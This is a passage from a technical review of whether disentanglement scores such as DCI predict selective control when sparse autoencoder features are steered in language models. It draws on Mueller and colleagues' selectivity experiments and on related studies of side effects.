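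This is patching applied to part of a layer, and it was done seven years before the framework that Roy and colleagues describe as the first general one for VAEs. The groups were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the grouping on overlapping samples of channels, over 90% of the shared channels received the same label.

Besserve and colleagues distinguish this internal separation from separation in the code. Properties such as skin and hair colour are correlated across people, so a code with independent dimensions is unlikely to give each its own dimension, but different parts of the decoder may still produce them. DCI, MIG and SAP can't detect this separation within the decoder. Showing that it varies independently of the scores would require patching matching groups of channels in two trained VAEs with equal scores. Neither this study nor the 90-run study reports such a comparison.

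## High scores without selective control: features in language models

Leeb and colleagues found a VAE in which the DCI matrix linked object size to the wrong dimension for resizing the object. The same mistake can happen with language models, because researchers often choose an internal feature that tracks a concept and then adjust it to change the model's output. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) computed DCI-ES scores for such features and then tested whether adjusting a feature changed only the concept it tracked.

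### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

At each layer, a language model represents text as vectors of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns one of these vectors into a longer, mostly zero vector and then rebuilds the original from it. The entries of the longer vector are called features. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation when active. In VAE terms, the feature vector is the code, a feature is a code dimension, and a concept is a factor.

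A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of activations or features. Steering changes a feature while the model runs. To steer the model, Mueller and colleagues set the feature to five times its highest value in the training data, decoded the result, and added back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. The later layers then processed the changed activation as usual.

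DCI disentanglement (D) measures whether a feature represents a concept separately, meaning that over ordinary text it varies with that concept and no other. Steering sets the feature to a new value to test whether it controls the concept separately, which it does if only that concept changes in the rest of the model's computation.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, with positive sentiment and science as its domain. They generated about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

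They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the training sentences, with a correlation from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlations, which avoids the scoring problem in the earlier coin-flip example.

They trained four kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A ReLU SAE has a penalty on the total size of its features, which pushes many of them to zero. A Top-K SAE keeps only the 128 largest features. SpADE activates features according to their distance from the input, and a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. They trained the SSAEs on the final layer of each model and the other SAEs on the middle layer. For comparison, they included public SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

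### High disentanglement and low completeness

Every kind of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and relatively low on completeness (C). A simple probe could therefore recover the concepts, and most features seemed to relate to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features.

To see how many, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most SAEs, accuracy began to level off at about ten features per concept, but for ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

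Completeness would not be very low just because ten features shared a concept. The Top-K SAE for Pythia has 128 active features, about 2.4% of the total, so it has roughly 5,000 in total. If ten of them shared a concept equally, completeness (C) would be 1 − log₅₀₀₀ 10, or 0.73. A much lower score would mean that the DCI probe spread importance over hundreds of features, some of them perhaps only by chance.

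Other concepts need far more features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of features that can switch the country a model associates with a city. In three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features, the search selected between 2,828 and 12,900. A set that has to work for many countries can be expected to be larger than one for three kinds of sentiment, but these results are still a reason not to treat ten as typical.

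The high D also calls for some caution, because the code is thousands of times longer than the list of concepts. Joshi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, found that extra dimensions can make a mixed code look disentangled. The random-code baseline they recommend would show how much of the SAEs' D comes from the code's length alone.

Mueller and colleagues predicted from the high D that steering a feature would affect only its own concept, and from the low C that one feature might not be enough to steer a concept in every context.

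### Steering one feature at a time

For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they steered one feature and used linear probes on the model's final layer to measure what changed. They defined the feature's selectivity as

selectivity = |change in log p(target value)| / Σ |change in log p(other value)|

where the sum runs over the values of the other concepts. It leaves out the other values of the same concept, since more positive sentiment has to mean less negative or neutral sentiment.

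The table gives the mean selectivity from the 2025 version of the paper, with the highest score for any feature in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |
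| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) |

Selectivity has no upper limit, because a perfectly selective feature would make the denominator 0. The four concepts have 11 values in total, so each target has seven to nine values outside its own concept. A feature that changed all 11 equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. With eight outside values, a feature that scores 0.30 changes them, on average, 42% as much as its target.

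Steering raised the target concept. When Mueller and colleagues steered a science feature in Gemma, for instance, a story that began "Once upon a time" became one about a girl with congenital heart disease. But even with the best SAEs, steering measurably affected many unrelated concepts. The correlation in the training data made little difference, so it doesn't explain these side effects.

A second score, independence, measures how much a concept responds to its own feature compared with the features for other concepts. Its mean was between 0.21 and 0.42.

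The selectivity formula may exaggerate some side effects. Raising a probability from 0.5 can increase its logarithm by at most 0.69, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the logarithm by 2.3. A side effect that makes a value less likely can therefore outweigh an equally strong effect on the target. This can't fully explain the side effects, because the researchers also plotted changes in log-odds, which have no such ceiling, and still found effects across concepts.

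The choice of features could also have affected the result. In the 2025 version, Mueller and colleagues chose each feature by its effect on a final-layer probe, estimated from the model's gradients. They did this because Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. If so, steering might have tested different features from the ones responsible for the high D.

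Mueller and colleagues published a revised version in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. In it, they chose features by their correlation with the concept and used gradients only as a check. Both methods gave similar patterns, though selectivity was slightly lower for the features chosen by gradients. So the side effects also occur with features that track a concept closely.

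The study shows that a high D isn't sufficient for selective control, but it can't show that D is uninformative, because every SAE had a high D. Testing whether selectivity rises with D would require SAEs with a wide range of D. Leeb and colleagues had such a range in their eight VAEs, and found that D correlated strongly with their intervention-based score.

### Why effects can add up without being selective

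Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together. The combined change in a concept's log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. The features therefore barely interacted, although they were not selective.

A made-up example shows how both can be true.

| Steered feature | Change in sentiment | Change in domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
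| B | 0.5 | 3 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 4 |

Steering feature A has the same effect whether or not feature B is also steered, so the two features don't interact. But steering either one changes both concepts.

The paper calls this lack of interaction disjointness, and its first version presented it as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces of the activations. The test doesn't establish that, because two features with the same decoder direction would also have additive effects if the rest of the model responded linearly. The appendix of the revised version describes disjointness as the absence of interaction, which is what the test measures.

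Additive effects are useful because they make combinations predictable. If the effects in the example also scaled with steering strength, we could cancel the side effect on domain by steering A at full strength and B at minus one third. Sentiment would still rise by 1.83.

Effects don't always scale this way. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) steered features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, and compared the effects with predictions that assume a linear relation between steering strength and effect. For most features, the predictions were close when the strength equalled the feature's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, the strength that Mueller and colleagues used, the effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

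### The warning from completeness

The low C showed that these SAE codes were not one-to-one, so changing a single feature might not work as intended. This may also help explain the side effects.

Take the copied code from earlier, with c_1 = c_2 = z_1 and c_3 = z_2, and let z_1 be sentiment and z_2 domain. Suppose the later layers compute

sentiment = (c_1 + c_2) / 2
domain = c_3 + 0.5c_1 − 0.5c_2

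On ordinary text, c_1 and c_2 are always equal, so they cancel in the second line and the model reads domain perfectly. As before, D is perfect but C is not. But raising c_1 alone by 1 raises both sentiment and domain by 0.5. Raising both c_1 and c_2 by 1 raises sentiment by 1 and leaves domain unchanged.

In this case the side effect comes from steering only one of the features that hold the concept. It is an open question whether trained models behave this way. One could test it by steering all ten or so features for a concept together, in their normal proportions, and measuring selectivity again. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) provides some indirect support: it reports that combining similar features improves steering, though better steering doesn't have to mean fewer side effects.

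Removing a feature instead of steering it wouldn't avoid the problem. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, points out that when several features share a concept, the others can still produce the same effect after one is removed. The test then underestimates the group's role.

Even perfect scores wouldn't guarantee selective control at high steering strengths. Suppose c_1 = z_1 and c_2 = z_2, both always between 0 and 1 on ordinary text, and the model computes domain as c_2 + max(0, c_1 − 1). The extra term is always 0 on ordinary text, but setting c_1 to 5 adds 4 to domain, although D, C, informativeness and explicitness are all 1. Mueller and colleagues write that with these four scores at 1, one could predict the effects of steering by linear extrapolation, but that holds only if the later layers keep responding linearly beyond the range of the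 data.

### Side effects from later layers

The extra term in the last example belongs to the later layers, so no score computed from the feature vector could detect it. What the model has learned about language could produce a similar effect. Scientific writing uses the passive voice more than most fiction does, so a model steered towards science may also use the passive more. The two concepts would then be separate in the features but linked in the later computation, and the link would reflect a real pattern in text.

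Later layers may not explain all the side effects, though. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer, where they also placed the probes. If they also steered the SSAE features there, no later layer could have caused the side effects. Yet the SSAEs were about as unselective as the others in most settings. Their effects would also add up automatically in that case, because a linear probe's output changes by the sum of the separate changes. The R² for SSAEs was 1.00 in every case, which is consistent with this.

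Overlap between decoder directions could cause side effects in any layer. Pythia-70M has 512 activations per layer, so the directions of about 5,000 features can't all be at right angles to each other. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, pushing the activation by 1 along one also moves it by 0.3 along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes how steering a feature in a crowded neighbourhood also pushes the activation along nearby directions. This makes the target behaviour easier to trigger if the neighbouring features share it, and presumably causes unwanted changes if they don't.

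Hoang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on later layers. They removed one SAE feature at a time from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the model's scores for possible next words changed across many prompts. Removing a feature with a fixed role in the output would change the scores in roughly the same direction every time, but few features behaved this way.

The consistency of a feature's effects depended partly on its role. Features for stable facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects that varied within a few directions. Features that help the model copy a word or apply a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects. A copying feature, for example, should promote a different word in each prompt, so inconsistent effects on particular words don't mean that a feature lacks a single function.

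### What ordinary text leaves undetermined

Guo and colleagues prove a general limit on scores that use only observed activations and outputs. Suppose the activations never vary in a certain direction on ordinary text. One can then add a term to the model's response that depends only on movement in that direction, without changing any observed output or any score computed from the observations. But the effect of steering in that direction can then take any value. The black-box argument applies the same reasoning to networks that agree on all the data.

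The proof applies only if steering moves the activation outside the directions that occur in the data. Guo and colleagues scored groups of at most 11 prompts, which cover at most ten directions, so almost all of each steering change was outside them. Mueller and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of sentences, which could cover many more directions, so the proof may have little bearing on their experiment. However, steering to five times the maximum activation still goes beyond the observed range.

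The limit also does not apply to anyone with access to the model's internals, because gradients show how the output would respond to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues tested gradients and a linear probe by removing single features. Gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the linear probe did so in 17% to 35%.

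In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Across 28 comparisons, gradients identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the importance test three times and the probe once.

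Probes can also fail because they read too few positions in the prompt, a fault in their setup that is unrelated to later layers. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features affected the output while the probe predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last word of the prompt, the only position the probe read. Reading more positions removes much of this error, but Guo and colleagues found that such probes still overstated the effects overall.

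### Predicting side effects in advance

Some measurements made before steering help predict its side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models, including Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and counted how many features in a later layer changed. The predictors included how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction points towards particular output words. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.61 for Pythia and 0.38 for Gemma.

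Two of these predictors rely on the decoder or the output weights, which DCI doesn't use. Their success shows that one can learn something about side effects without steering, but not that DCI could predict them.

The practical benefit varied by model. Duan compared features predicted to behave well with features predicted to behave badly on new text, counting how many features changed relative to the size of the effect on the output. By this measure, the better group caused 26% fewer changes in Llama-3.1-8B but only 4% fewer in Gemma. In Pythia, the difference was not statistically significant.

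Sparsity may also reduce side effects, even if it doesn't remove them. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares a sparse autoencoder with an otherwise identical one whose training penalty doesn't produce sparse features. Both could steer a representation towards a chosen class, but the sparse version moved it less in relation to the other classes. Mueller and colleagues' selectivity table for SAEs has no such baseline, so its low scores don't show that SAE features are less selective than other ways of steering.
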